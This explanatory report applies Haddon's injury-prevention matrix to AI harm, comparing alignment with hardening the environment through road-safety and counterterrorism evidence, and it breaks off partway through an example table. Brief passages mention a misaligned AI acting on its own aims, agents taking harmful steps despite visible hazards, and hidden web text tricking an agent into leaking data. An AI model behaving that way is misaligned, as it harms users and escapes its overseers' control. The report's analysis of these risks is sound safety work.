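# Hardening the environment versus aligning the AI as strategies against AI harm

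## What is the Haddon matrix?

There are two ways to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does. Developers can change the AI system so that it neither causes harm nor helps anyone cause it, and governments, companies and the public can change what surrounds the system so that harmful attempts fail or do little damage. Suppose a criminal wants to use an AI model to break into a hospital's network and hold its patient records to ransom. The model's developer can train it to refuse, add a filter that blocks such requests, or give access only to customers who have proved their identity. The hospital can fix the flaws in its software and keep copies of its records offline, so that the wards can keep working after a break-in. These measures all take money and skilled labour, and whoever funds them has to decide how to divide both among them.

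Training the model to refuse is an example of alignment, which means training and designing an AI system to pursue intended aims and refuse to cause serious harm. The filter and the identity check are safeguards, which are measures a developer places around a model, as distinct from the model's own dispositions. The hospital's repairs and offline copies are hardening, which means changing the surroundings, or the people and systems at risk, so that harmful attempts fail or do less damage. Hardening works the same way whichever AI the criminal uses, including one whose developer took no precautions.

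Policy documents on AI now divide the subject along similar lines. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of international research priorities, has separate chapters on building reliable systems, controlling them, and "societal resilience", which includes responding to incidents. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found significant limits in technical safeguards and called for stronger critical infrastructure, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The report also concluded that layered safeguards and societal resilience will both be necessary, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. A government that accepts this conclusion still has to decide how much to spend on safeguards and how much on resilience.

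The Haddon matrix is a planning table for weighing ways to reduce harm. Its rows are the phases of a harmful event (before, during and after), and its columns are the person at risk, the thing that carries the harm and the surroundings. William Haddon Jr., a public health physician who in 1966 became the first head of the US government's highway safety bureau, devised it for road safety. Officials in that field could try to make drivers behave better, or they could build cars and roads that do less damage when drivers behave badly, which is the same choice this report considers for AI.

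### Origins in crash research

Haddon credited much of the field to Hugh De Haven, an inventor who never finished an engineering degree. Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, describes how De Haven was the only survivor when two training aircraft collided in midair in 1917. He spent six months recovering from abdominal and leg injuries, then the rest of the war collecting the bodies of casualties. Most people then thought air crashes were not survivable and attributed the exceptions to luck. De Haven came to believe that engineers could have removed many causes of death if they had had enough crash data.

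In 1935, after seeing a car crash that badly injured the driver's face, De Haven began his own studies. He dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet, examined patterns of head injury in hospital patients who had fallen, and collected newspaper reports of people who had survived long falls. For eight of these falls, he calculated the forces and compared them with the injuries. He published the results, which covered falls of 50 to 150 feet, in the journal *War Medicine* in 1942.

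If a body falls from a height *h* and stops over a distance *d*, its average deceleration is *h/d* times gravity, ignoring air resistance. A 100-foot fall that ends within one inch, on concrete, produces an average deceleration of 1,200 times gravity. The same fall into two feet of loose earth produces 50 times gravity, although the body lands at the same speed. De Haven's insight, according to Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), was that the outcome depends on the body's injury thresholds and the conditions of impact, not on velocity alone.

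The eight survivors showed that the human body tolerates far more force than doctors and engineers had assumed, which was enough for De Haven to justify redesigning cockpits and cars. Because they were chosen for having survived, their cases cannot show how many people die in such falls. New York's chief medical examiner had objected in 1941 that no two humans are alike, so nobody could generalise about injuries from one person to another. De Haven's research project at Cornell's medical college, which began in 1942, addressed this objection by recording many crashes in a standard form. Further evidence came from the Air Force officer John Stapp, who, properly strapped in, slowed from 632 miles per hour to zero in 1.4 seconds, an average of about 20 times gravity, without permanent injury, as Baker and Haddon (1974) recount in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*.

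De Haven had shown that people could survive crashes. Haddon wanted a theory of injury as general as the theory of infection, in which each disease requires a specific organism. The epidemiologist John Gordon had made a start in 1949 by pointing out that injuries, like infections, have seasons, local epidemics and long-term trends. But Gordon chose things such as a loose floorboard or a glass-panelled door as the counterpart of the germ. Haddon thought this was a mistake because people can suffer the same injuries without a floorboard or door being involved.

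James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell, wrote in 1961 that "injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange." The energy may be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon independently reached nearly the same view three months later and extended it to harms that Gibson's sentence does not obviously cover. Drowning, carbon monoxide and cyanide interfere with the body's normal exchange of energy. Frostbite comes from the absence of heat, and Haddon called such absences "negative agents".

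Haddon therefore distinguished three things that everyday talk about accidents confuses. The causal agent is whatever a specific harm cannot occur without, such as mechanical energy in a crash. (Haddon's word was "agent"; the longer term avoids confusion with an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions with software tools over many steps.) The vehicle is what carries the causal agent to its victim, as a car carries mechanical energy, a power line carries electricity and a hot rivet carries heat. A living carrier, such as a venomous snake, is called a vector. The host is the person who suffers the harm or, in wider uses of the scheme, the organisation or system that does. Haddon compared confusing a car with the energy it carries to confusing a mosquito with the malaria parasite. The distinction is useful in practice because engineers can redesign cars and people can keep out of their way,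 even though nobody can abolish mechanical energy.

Hosts also differ in how easily they are injured. The same blow does more harm to a person with haemophilia or brittle bones, and treatment that raises resistance prevents injury just as vaccination prevents infection.

### The phases and the columns

*The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, an address Haddon gave in the late 1960s, divides the road problem into three phases. The pre-crash phase covers things that make a crash more likely, such as drunken driving, blowouts and badly designed roads. The crash phase covers what determines whether anyone is hurt once a crash has begun, and how badly, such as whether the doors burst open or the steering shaft points at the driver's chest. The post-crash phase covers what determines whether survivors stay alive. American towns had badly neglected this last phase.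 Haddon cited a survey of 133 cities and towns, published in 1967, in which 38 per cent had no agency controlling the establishment of ambulance services.

Haddon estimated that at least one car in five would eventually be in a crash in which someone was injured by hitting the car's interior. He was responding to people at the time who held that crashes were too rare for carmakers to design for. His estimate implied that manufacturers could expect crashes as a normal part of a car's use, whoever was to blame for each one.

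The phases apply to disease as well. Before the polio vaccine, parents kept children away from swimming pools during epidemics, which is a pre-event measure because it reduces contact with the virus. Vaccination is an event-phase measure because the virus still reaches the child but does not cause paralysis. Treatment and rehabilitation of paralysed patients are post-event measures. A measure belongs to the phase in which it takes effect, so a sprinkler is an event-phase measure even though builders install it years before any fire. Whoever draws up the table also has to define "the event". In a house fire, it could be the dropped cigarette, the burning sofa or the first breath of smoke, and the same countermeasure may change rows depending on which one they choose.

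The columns in Haddon's simplest version are human, vehicle (or vector) and environment. Planners often split the environment column into a physical part, such as the road surface, and a sociocultural part, such as drink-driving laws. Haddon described a family of matrices that users would vary to suit their purpose. His 1980 example was an industrial machine that can injure its operator.

| Phase | Human | Vehicle (the machine) | Environment |
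|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Improve workers' ability to avoid injury | Shield the moving parts | Provide better supervision |
| Event | Do not hire workers with low injury thresholds | Fit an automatic shutoff and alarm that act if the machine catches a worker | Provide alarms that other people can set off |
| Post-event | Teach workers how to respond when injured | Fit an emergency release, to free a hand still caught after the machine has stopped | Provide emergency care, later care and rehabilitation |

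Below these nine cells, Haddon added a row for results, which lists the damage to people, equipment and the wider surroundings, with the costs of each and a grand total. Measures are sorted by when they take effect. An employer makes hiring decisions long before any accident, but the hiring measure belongs in the event row because a worker's fragility matters only once the machine has caught an arm. The cells list possible measures rather than recommended ones. Some are unfair or unwise, and planners still have to weigh cost, effectiveness and fairness.

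Haddon meant planners to go through the table cell by cell and ask what they already spend there, how well it works, what research exists, and what further measures would cost and achieve. This shows them which cells are blank or neglected. For example, a factory that had put its whole safety budget into training would find all of that money in the human column.

The cells can also hold risk factors instead of countermeasures. In *Injury Prevention, Violence Prevention, and Trauma Care*, a history from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Sleet, Dahlberg and colleagues fill in a matrix for car crashes this way. Their pre-crash factors include alcohol use, brake condition and road curvature, and their post-crash factors include age, fuel-tank integrity and access to emergency calls. They label the middle column "agent", although brakes and fuel tanks are parts of the vehicle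 in Haddon's sense. Later versions of the table often confuse the two terms.

### Ten strategies for reducing damage

Haddon also worked on a second scheme, which he thought in many respects more satisfactory than the matrix. It began in 1962 as an analysis of damage by energy, took its mature form in a 1970 essay called "On the Escape of Tigers", and by 1980 had grown to cover hazards of every kind. The ten strategies, with one of Haddon's examples for each, are these:

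1. Prevent the creation of the hazard: do not produce plutonium.
2. Reduce the amount of the hazard: put less lead in paint.
3. Prevent the release of a hazard that already exists: bolt or timber the roof of a mine.
4. Modify the rate or spatial distribution of its release: fit control rods to a reactor.
5. Separate the hazard from what needs protection, in time or space: evacuate people.
6. Put a material barrier between them: wear surgeon's gloves.
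7. Modify the basic qualities of the hazard: use roadside poles that break away when a car hits them.
8. Make what needs protection more resistant: immunise people.
9. Begin to counter the damage already done: free trapped miners.
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate: rebuild after an earthquake.

Haddon claimed that these strategies cover every measure available against damage from any environmental hazard, including weapons and governments that wage war. The claim is plausible because the list runs from the creation of a hazard to the repair of the damage it causes, and any intervention has to fall somewhere in that sequence. The strategies range from banning a substance to caring for people it has poisoned, but the list does not rank them. Haddon did not argue that planners should prefer the ones near the top.

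Runyan and Baker (2009) found two uses for the 1973 version of the list in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*. The list's first strategy prompts planners to ask whether a dangerous product needs to exist, a question that people skip when they take the product for granted. Most of the other nine lead towards changes in the surroundings that protect whole populations without anyone having to remember to do anything.

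### Passive and active protection

Haddon introduced the terms "passive" and "active" protection in the early 1960s. Passive protection works without any action by the person it protects, while active protection requires action each time. Baker and Haddon illustrated the difference with drinking water. A city that purifies its supply protects everyone who drinks tap water, including careless people and small children, while a city that tells residents to boil their water protects them only when they boil it.

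The benefit of an active measure is roughly its effectiveness when used, multiplied by the share of occasions on which people use it. A precaution that would stop 80 per cent of infections, taken half the time, stops about 40 per cent. Haddon treated active and passive as the two ends of a scale, with many measures in between. Vaccination is close to the passive end because people have to act only once or a few times.

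Passive protection moves the work of preventing harm from millions of users to the few people who run a waterworks or design a car, and that shift makes it a political matter. Electrical safety had made this shift with little dispute. Insulation, fuses and circuit breakers provide nearly all of the protection, and nobody relies on householders to be careful with bare wires. But with cars, Haddon described more than twelve years of conflict within the US government over whether manufacturers should have to provide automatic crash protection. The companies maintained that safety was the individual's responsibility.

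Haddon was a party to that conflict. By 1980 he was president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurers' body that pressed for better crash protection, and he wrote that passive measures had consistently proved "much more efficacious" than active ones. The record of seat belts and airbags is one way to test that claim.

### Choosing by effect

The matrix and the list of strategies produce more options than any budget can pay for. Baker and Haddon argued that effort should go to the measures that most reduce losses. People commonly decide how much effort to put into countering a factor by how important it is in causing the harm, which Baker and Haddon advised against.

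Alcohol was their hardest case. Studies in the 1960s found that between half and three-quarters of the drivers who died in crashes for which they were apparently responsible had been drinking. Whether at least half of the safety budget should therefore go to fighting drink-driving depends on how well the available measures work. In an invented example, if drink plays a part in half of all road deaths and a publicity campaign prevents one in twenty of those, the campaign cuts total deaths by 2.5 per cent. If guardrails could make a difference in only a fifth of deaths but prevent half of those, they cut the total by 10 per cent. A planner would then compare what the two programmes cost.

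Another advantage of guardrails and airbags, in Baker and Haddon's account, is that they help in crashes with many different causes, whereas a measure aimed at one cause does nothing about the others. A guardrail helps when the driver is drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, and when a tyre bursts, the brakes fail or the road is icy.

Baker and Haddon also rejected the saying that a safety measure is worth it "if it saves just one life". The saying is false whenever the same money would save two lives somewhere else. They admitted that their rule, which ranks measures by effect, is hard to follow because adequate evaluations were rare and most decisions rested on what seemed reasonable. The rule depends on good estimates of effect, and where those are missing, planners tend to focus on causes instead, which are easier to see.

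People often confuse what mainly causes a harm with where it is easiest to prevent, and the rule separates the two. An AI model's behaviour may be the main cause of some harm even if the harm is easier to prevent elsewhere. But Baker and Haddon's reasoning doesn't imply that changing the surroundings is always better, and they wanted a mixture of measures from all three phases.

### Haddon's two cautions

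Planners have since used the matrix in fields far from road safety. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* (2005) applied it to epidemics and equated its three rows with the primary, secondary and tertiary prevention of disease. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* (2019) applied it to terrorist bombings of underground trains. This harm is intentional, and an attacker who meets a barrier may look for a way around it.

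In 1980, Haddon attached two cautions to both of his schemes, and they matter more the further the schemes are taken from their original field. First, he wrote that the matrix and the strategies are aids to thought and teaching and don't provide a formula for what to do in a given case. Each case has to be "dealt with on its own at least partially unique merits". His second caution was that the schemes can't determine what a society should want. Once a government has decided to reduce workplace injuries, it can use them to find and compare the means, but it has to make that decision on other grounds.

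Haddon's other caution was that the schemes centre on ways of reducing losses, and people can often reduce losses without knowing exactly what causes them. Pasteurising milk prevents disease even if the dairy doesn't know which germs a batch contains. Officials can evacuate the neighbourhood of a burning chemical plant before anyone has identified the fumes. Guards and insulation prevent injuries no matter why people come into contact with machines and wires.

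Each of these cases still requires some knowledge. The dairy has to know that heat kills germs, and the electrician has to know that current passes easily through copper and hardly at all through rubber. But they don't need to know the history of the particular event, such as which germ was present or why this person touched this wire.

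## Did changing surroundings prevent more injuries than changing behaviour?

Haddon's claim for passive protection is easiest to test with seat belts, which work only when fastened. In 1974 about three in four American drivers still didn't fasten theirs. Over the next four decades, officials tried persuading these drivers, compelling them, and having cars built that would protect them anyway.

### Persuasion and compulsion

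Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974), in *A controlled study of the effect of television messages*, tested whether television could persuade people to wear seat belts. They used a town whose television system ran on two separate cables, designed for marketing research. After surveying drivers to learn what distinguished belt users from non-users, they showed belt messages to households on one cable and used those on the other for comparison. Belt use did not differ significantly between the two groups. Baker and Haddon added that professionals had made the messages, that viewers saw them many times, and that a national version would have cost about seven million dollars. Haddon was one of the experimenters and had a stake in the result. But because both groups lived in the same town, local news or policing is unlikely to have hidden an effect.

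Later attempts had mixed results. Waller, Li and colleagues (1984), in *Evaluation of the effect of perception of risk messages*, gave people short messages about injury risk and followed up by telephone, but could not conclude that observed belt use rose. In Britain, carmakers had to fit front belts from 1965, but only 30 per cent of drivers wore them by the early 1970s despite intensive advertising, according to *Paternalism in Historical Context*. Persuasion did best in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use* (Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues, 2022), a randomised trial with 218 young adults who did not always buckle up. After six weeks of automated text messages, 41 per cent said they always wore a belt, against 20 per cent of the control group. This suggests that repeated personal messages can work where broadcasts fail, although the participants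 reported their own belt use over a short period, which is weaker evidence than roadside observation.

Engineers also designed cars to get people to wear seat belts. Cars of the 1972 model year had a buzzer and a warning light, which had no substantial effect because most people found ways around them. Many 1974 models had a starter lock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. In early results, about half of drivers wore belts in cars with the lock, compared with a quarter in cars without it. That was a large gain, but almost half of drivers still didn't wear belts in cars with the lock, which was meant to make belts unavoidable.

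A safety measure that works on the road can still fail if voters dislike it enough. Drivers resented the locks, and in October 1974 Congress barred the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the successor to the bureau Haddon had led, from requiring them.

Laws requiring people to wear belts did last, though they took years to pass. British politicians made at least ten attempts between 1973 and 1981 before belt use became compulsory in 1983. New York passed the first American state law in 1984. *Reducing Motor Vehicle-Related Injuries at an Arizona Indian Reservation* describes a more recent case, on the San Carlos Apache Reservation. Observed belt use there stayed below 20 per cent from 2004 to 2010 and was 19 per cent in 2011. It rose to 30 per cent in early 2012, while police were only giving warnings under a new law, and reached 47 per cent in 2013, after they began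 enforcing it fully.

A seat-belt law is hard to classify as a change to surroundings or to behaviour. It belongs to the sociocultural environment in Haddon's table, but it protects people only by changing what they do.

### Lives saved by each technology

Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* brings together NHTSA's evaluations of nearly every life-saving device that manufacturers added to American cars and light trucks between about 1960 and 2010. Kahane estimated that these devices saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012.

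| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Share of total | Action needed on each trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 54% | Fasten the belt (except for a few automatic belts) |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 79,989 | 13% | None |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 | 7% | None |
| Stronger door locks, latches and hinges | 42,135 | 7% | None |
| Safer instrument panels and head padding | 34,477 | 6% | None |
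| Side-impact protection | 32,288 | 5% | None |
| Better brakes | 18,350 | 3% | None |
| Child safety seats | 9,891 | 2% | An adult secures the child |
| Everything else | about 23,800 | 4% | None |

More than half of the lives saved therefore came from devices that someone has to use every time. Passive protection does not always save more lives than active protection. Seat belts rank above airbags and padded dashboards in the table because a belt protects its wearer very well and most Americans eventually began to wear one.

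The timing also shows how much depended on whether people wore their belts. The number of lives saved each year reached about 4,000 in 1978 and stayed near that level for six years while belt use fell. It then more than doubled, from 4,835 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988, although the cars had hardly changed. NHTSA attributes the jump to state laws that led millions of people to buckle belts "that had already been in their vehicles for years".

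The number of lives saved by each technology is less certain than the total. Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers killed in frontal crashes between vehicles, all unbelted and in cars built to 1960 standards. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have cut these deaths by 12.1 per cent, to 879. Belts would have cut the remainder by 42 per cent, to 510, and airbags would have cut that by 25.3 per cent, to 381. In this order, belts save 369 people and airbags 129. If airbags were counted before belts, with the same percentages, belts would save 276 and airbags 222. The total for all three devices is 619 either way. Kahane's model counts older devices first, which favours belts over airbags. NHTSA's official estimate of the lives belts saved in 2012, which counts only the deaths that would have followed if everyone had stopped wearing them, is 12,174, against 15,485 in Kahane's model.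 Belts save far more lives than any other device by either estimate.

Active protection also tends to miss the people who need it most. In 2019, 90.7 per cent of Americans in front seats wore belts, according to the roadside survey in NHTSA's *Occupant Protection*. But the following year's edition shows that 47 per cent of the vehicle occupants killed in 2019 were unbelted. If belts halved the risk of death and everyone crashed equally often, the unbelted 9 per cent would account for only about 17 per cent of deaths. Some of the gap arises because the survey covers only front seats in daylight, but much of it is probably because people who don't wear belts also drive more dangerously. An airbag protects those people too, which supports Haddon's side of the argument even though belts have saved more lives.

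The programme as a whole was worth far more than it cost. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a newer total of more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) puts the cost over those years at about $1 trillion, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn, and the benefits at $17.3 trillion. Most of that benefit is the value assigned to life and health, but the economic savings alone, such as avoided medical bills and lost work, came to $3.7 trillion. The analysis leaves out the cost of publicity campaigns and most other efforts to raise belt use, so it can't show whether a dollar spent on enforcing belt laws saved more lives than a dollar spent on airbags.

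### Do protected drivers take more risks?

All these estimates assume that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. The economist Sam Peltzman disputed this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to be careful, and may give up some of the added safety by driving faster. Economists call this response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. Engineering studies at the time implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required safety devices. Peltzman concluded that changes in driving had cancelled virtually all of this gain. Figures for successive years suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but had led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

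Deaths equal the number of crashes multiplied by the chance of dying in each one. If a device cuts that chance by 20 per cent, drivers cancel the benefit only if they crash 25 per cent more often. A more protective device would take a larger increase in crashes to offset.

NHTSA estimates that by 2012 safety technology, including the greater use of belts, had cut the risk of death in the average vehicle by 56 per cent since 1960. All the other influences on deaths per mile together became 57 per cent less dangerous, when they would have had to become more than twice as dangerous to cancel that gain. Deaths per mile fell by 81 per cent overall. Drivers therefore cannot have fully offset the protection by taking more risks, unless some other improvement was enormous. They could still have offset part of it, because better roads, faster ambulances, less drunken driving and an older population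 could hide some additional recklessness. The figures also cover only people inside vehicles, while Peltzman was mainly worried about people outside them.

Cohen and Einav (2003) tested the idea more directly in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, using belt-use records from every US state. They found that wearing a belt reduced total road deaths, though by considerably less than NHTSA's estimates implied. They found no significant support for the theory that wearing one makes people drive carelessly.

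Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) got a result closer to Peltzman's in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. They followed individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggested that drivers had given up the added safety to make faster trips. That explanation is plausible for brakes, since drivers can feel a car stop better and adjust, but less so for airbags, which they don't notice until they crash. The airbag result is also hard to reconcile with NHTSA's finding that airbags cut deaths among belted drivers by about a quarter in frontal crashes between vehicles. But NHTSA's evaluators often compare people who have already crashed, so their methods can miss any additional crashes caused by riskier driving.

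Risk compensation probably reduces the benefit of some safety devices, but the evidence is against Peltzman's stronger claim that it eliminates the benefit of all of them.

### Displacement

People who intend harm may respond to protection in a more damaging way than drivers who speed up in safer cars. When a defence blocks one tool, target or method, they may switch to another, which is called displacement. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses with limited resources. If one kind of attack becomes more expensive, he says, they substitute a similar kind.

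American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied what happened to other types of attack. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 to build a statistical model in which the number of each type of attack could depend on earlier numbers of the other types. With it, they could trace how a policy aimed at one type affected the others.

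They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, all increased. Similarly, fortifying embassies led to fewer barricade missions but more assassinations in the long run. Using threats to change attackers' behaviour did no better. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

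Other researchers have found similar results. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to research on crime, summarises a review of five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant, so we can't tell from these data whether the total number of attacks rose or fell. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they are less independent than they look. The reviewers found no evaluations of the security measures that airports adopted after 2001.

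Counting incidents also gives a hijacked airliner and the murder of one official equal weight, so it can overstate or understate the harm that a defence prevents. According to the US National Science Foundation, Todd Sandler concluded that attackers who bypassed fortified buildings to attack people may have carried out fewer recorded incidents but caused more casualties.

### Opponents who adapt

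A roadside tree stays where it is after engineers put up a guardrail, so planners can estimate the guardrail's benefit from the crashes at that bend alone, and the estimate remains good for years. In follow-up evaluations, NHTSA found that the effectiveness of seat belts and frontal airbags stayed quite stable over time.

When attackers adapt to a defence, planners have to subtract the harm the attackers do by other methods from the harm the defence blocks. Suppose a defence blocks *N* attacks that would each have done harm *H*, and a share *d* of the attackers switch to another method that does harm *K*. The defence then prevents a net harm of *N*(*H* − *dK*). If the second method does half as much harm as the first, the defence halves the damage even when every attacker switches. If it does twice as much, the defence makes things worse once more than half of them switch. To judge whether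 a barrier is worthwhile, defenders therefore have to study the attackers' next-best option as well as the barrier itself.

Economists who study terrorism build this response into their models. In the work reviewed in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), the government chooses its defences first, and the terrorists then choose their attacks in response. Haddon's table has no way to represent that second step. In *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies*, the experts who filled in the table listed the terrorists' determination and abilities among the pre-event factors, alongside the training of medical staff, as though both were fixed.

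Displacement can also shift harm onto people who had no say in the decision. If rich countries protect their own airports and offices, attackers may turn to countries that can't afford the same protection.

Hardening is still useful against people who intend harm. Attackers presumably start with the method that suits them best, so forcing them to switch usually leaves them with a worse one, and some will give up. Passive protection also keeps its main advantage, since a metal detector screens every passenger without requiring passengers to watch one another.

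Breadth of protection, which Baker and Haddon had counted in favour of guardrails and airbags, matters more when an opponent picks the cause of harm, because an attacker can avoid a narrow defence. Measures that limit damage afterwards are often the hardest to get around. In July 2005, bombers in London attacked three underground trains and a bus, leaving about 700 casualties. Screening at the stations would not have protected the bus passengers, but ambulance crews could treat the injured from all four explosions.

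## How does AI harm fit the matrix?

Nobody seems to have published a Haddon matrix for AI systems in general. In *From Sports to Safety*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the causes of sports accidents by the matrix's columns, but they did so to test whether AI models can foresee injuries. Planners in other fields have adapted the matrix for automated cars, computer failures, epidemics and war, and some of the problems they met also arise with AI.

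### Matrices in neighbouring fields

Automated cars are the closest case to AI harm, because software does the driving. Haddon's matrix treats the driver and the vehicle separately, which no longer works for a car that drives itself but may hand back control at any moment. Injury researchers therefore divided each column into a conventional and an autonomous part. A later proposal, for cars that need no driver on standby, has six columns: the human, the vehicle's software, its hardware, the communications network, the roads and the social environment.

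That proposal also borrows from psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents. Each safety measure is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Planners who combine the model with the matrix check whether a measure in one column covers a gap in another. For example, if a car's cameras miss a pedestrian, a low speed limit may still prevent a death. The proposal also warns about the assumptions behind protective devices. Engineers designed early airbags for an adult man sitting upright, and children and shorter women died as a result. Planners have to subtract any harm a protective measure causes from its benefit.

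*Lessons learned from 130-year of car and road traffic safety* (Kasbergen, 2020), a master's thesis at Leiden University, applies the matrix to physical harm that reaches people through computer networks. The columns are the person, the digital device, the networks and society. One of the main cases is the failure of the Dutch emergency telephone number for several hours in June 2019. A software flaw disrupted the routing of calls, and three backup systems failed because they had the same flaw. Dutch media reported that two people had probably died because help came too late. Backups add little protection if they fail for the same reason as the main system. The same would be true of an AI model that checks the work of a very similar model.

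Kasbergen shares Haddon's view that planners can reduce harm without first finding the culprit. In the thesis, Kasbergen favours passive measures built into devices and dismisses a compulsory licence for internet users as unrealistic. To limit harm after a failure, Kasbergen suggests insurance, non-digital alternatives such as cash, and emergency services that specialise in digital breakdowns. Kasbergen finds nothing to put in the matrix cell for society during the event.

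Pandemic planners could hardly use the middle column. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* explains that officials generally can't modify a virus, so the opportunities lie in the other columns. Thailand, for example, culled ducks and compensated the farmers. About 40 per cent of flocks had the virus in October 2004, and almost none did by March 2005. An AI model that runs on its developer's servers is much easier to change than a virus. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, is more like influenza because its developer can't recall or correct the copies already in circulation. Planners therefore have to rely on the other columns for such models.

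For *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response* (2022), Salio, Pirisi and colleagues gathered ten experts to plan emergency treatment posts near the fighting in a war. The experts listed 148 items, sorted them into the matrix and marked ten as priorities. Their "event" starts when a treatment post opens, not when the patients are attacked, and ends when the post closes or moves. That choice suits medical staff, who can't prevent the attack, but it excludes measures against the attackers. The matrix for bombings of underground trains also concentrates on medical care. A matrix for AI can cover more, because developers have some control over the attackers' tools. Salio and colleagues add that planners may rename the columns to suit the context, which is necessary for AI.

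### What goes in each column

When people misuse AI, the causal agent, without which the harm could not occur, is usually something other than the AI.

| Case | Host | Causal agent | Vehicle | Part played by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack | People who catch the disease | The pathogen | Air, surfaces and infected people | Carries know-how to the attacker |
| AI-assisted break-in | An organisation and those who depend on it | Harmful code | An email, a network connection or an AI agent | Writes the code, delivers it, or both |
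| Misaligned AI acting by itself | Whoever its actions harm | The AI | The accounts, tools and machines it controls | Source of the harm |

In the biological case, nobody can fall ill without the pathogen, but the attacker could have got the know-how without the AI, from a textbook or a trained colleague. Strictly speaking, the AI is not a vehicle in Haddon's sense either, because it carries knowledge to the attacker rather than the pathogen to the victims. Planners can still put it in the middle column for convenience, as long as they remember that it acts early, so changing it does nothing for people who have already caught the pathogen.

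In a computer break-in, the AI's place in the matrix depends on how much of the work the criminal hands over to it. If the criminal only uses a model to write the code, then emails the code to an employee, the email is the vehicle. If an AI agent finds the flaw, enters the network and runs the code, the AI agent is fully a vehicle, and cutting it off interrupts the attack.

A misaligned AI that acts by itself is the causal agent, because there would be no attack without its unintended aim. In that case, alignment removes the cause of the harm if it works. When a person misuses an AI, alignment only takes away one tool, and the person may find another. This difference is the main reason to compare alignment with hardening separately for the two cases.

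AI agents also do harm by mistake while carrying out a user's task. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports experiments that recreated such incidents, each in its own environment. The researchers counted something as a cause only if changing it alone reduced the harm, and they disregarded the agents' explanations, which are often wrong. Whether an incident happened again depended mostly on the environment and the task, not on the model. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions, the agent had already read tool output that showed the hazard, but no agent in any of the 164 named the hazard before acting.

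The researchers concluded that a warning should reach the AI agent when it acts, for instance in the output of the tool it is using. This change to the environment takes little effort and could help with any model. But in these sessions the harmful step served the user's task, and the AI agent had not recognised the danger. An AI pursuing its own aims might understand the warning and carry on.

Some AI systems do harm because their makers want them to. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) identifies six mechanisms by studying more than 200 recorded incidents and then checking the results against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: harmful design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI errors, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a working system in a particular setting. Harmful design includes apps that make fake nude images of real people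 without their consent. The developer of such an app doesn't want to train it to refuse, so the remedy has to come from outside. Hoffmann suggests banning uses that cause unacceptable harm.

Investigators of AI incidents use categories that resemble Haddon's columns. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates system factors, which are choices made in design and development, from contextual factors, such as the tools an AI agent can use. If text hidden on a web page tricks an agent into sending a user's private data to a stranger, the developer's failure to screen the incoming text is a system factor and the malicious page is a contextual one. The two categories can overlap, as with a reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour, which is part of the system but expresses a goal that comes from the task. A workable rule for the matrix is to put each countermeasure in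 the column of the thing it changes.

### A matrix for an attack on a water utility

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to break into the computers that run a town's water treatment works. The gang threatens to poison the supply with an overdose of a treatment chemical unless the utility pays. The event begins when the gang gets into the control system and ends when staff lock the gang out. The table below is original and covers this example.

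| Phase | Host (the utility and its customers) | Vehicle (the AI system) | Environment (suppliers, other utilities and government) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Manual valves: staff set the most dangerous controls by hand, so intruders can't reach them through a network | Refusal training and misuse filters: the model declines to write attack code, or a filter blocks the request | Equipment standards: the law requires manufacturers to remove common security flaws before they sell pumps and controllers |
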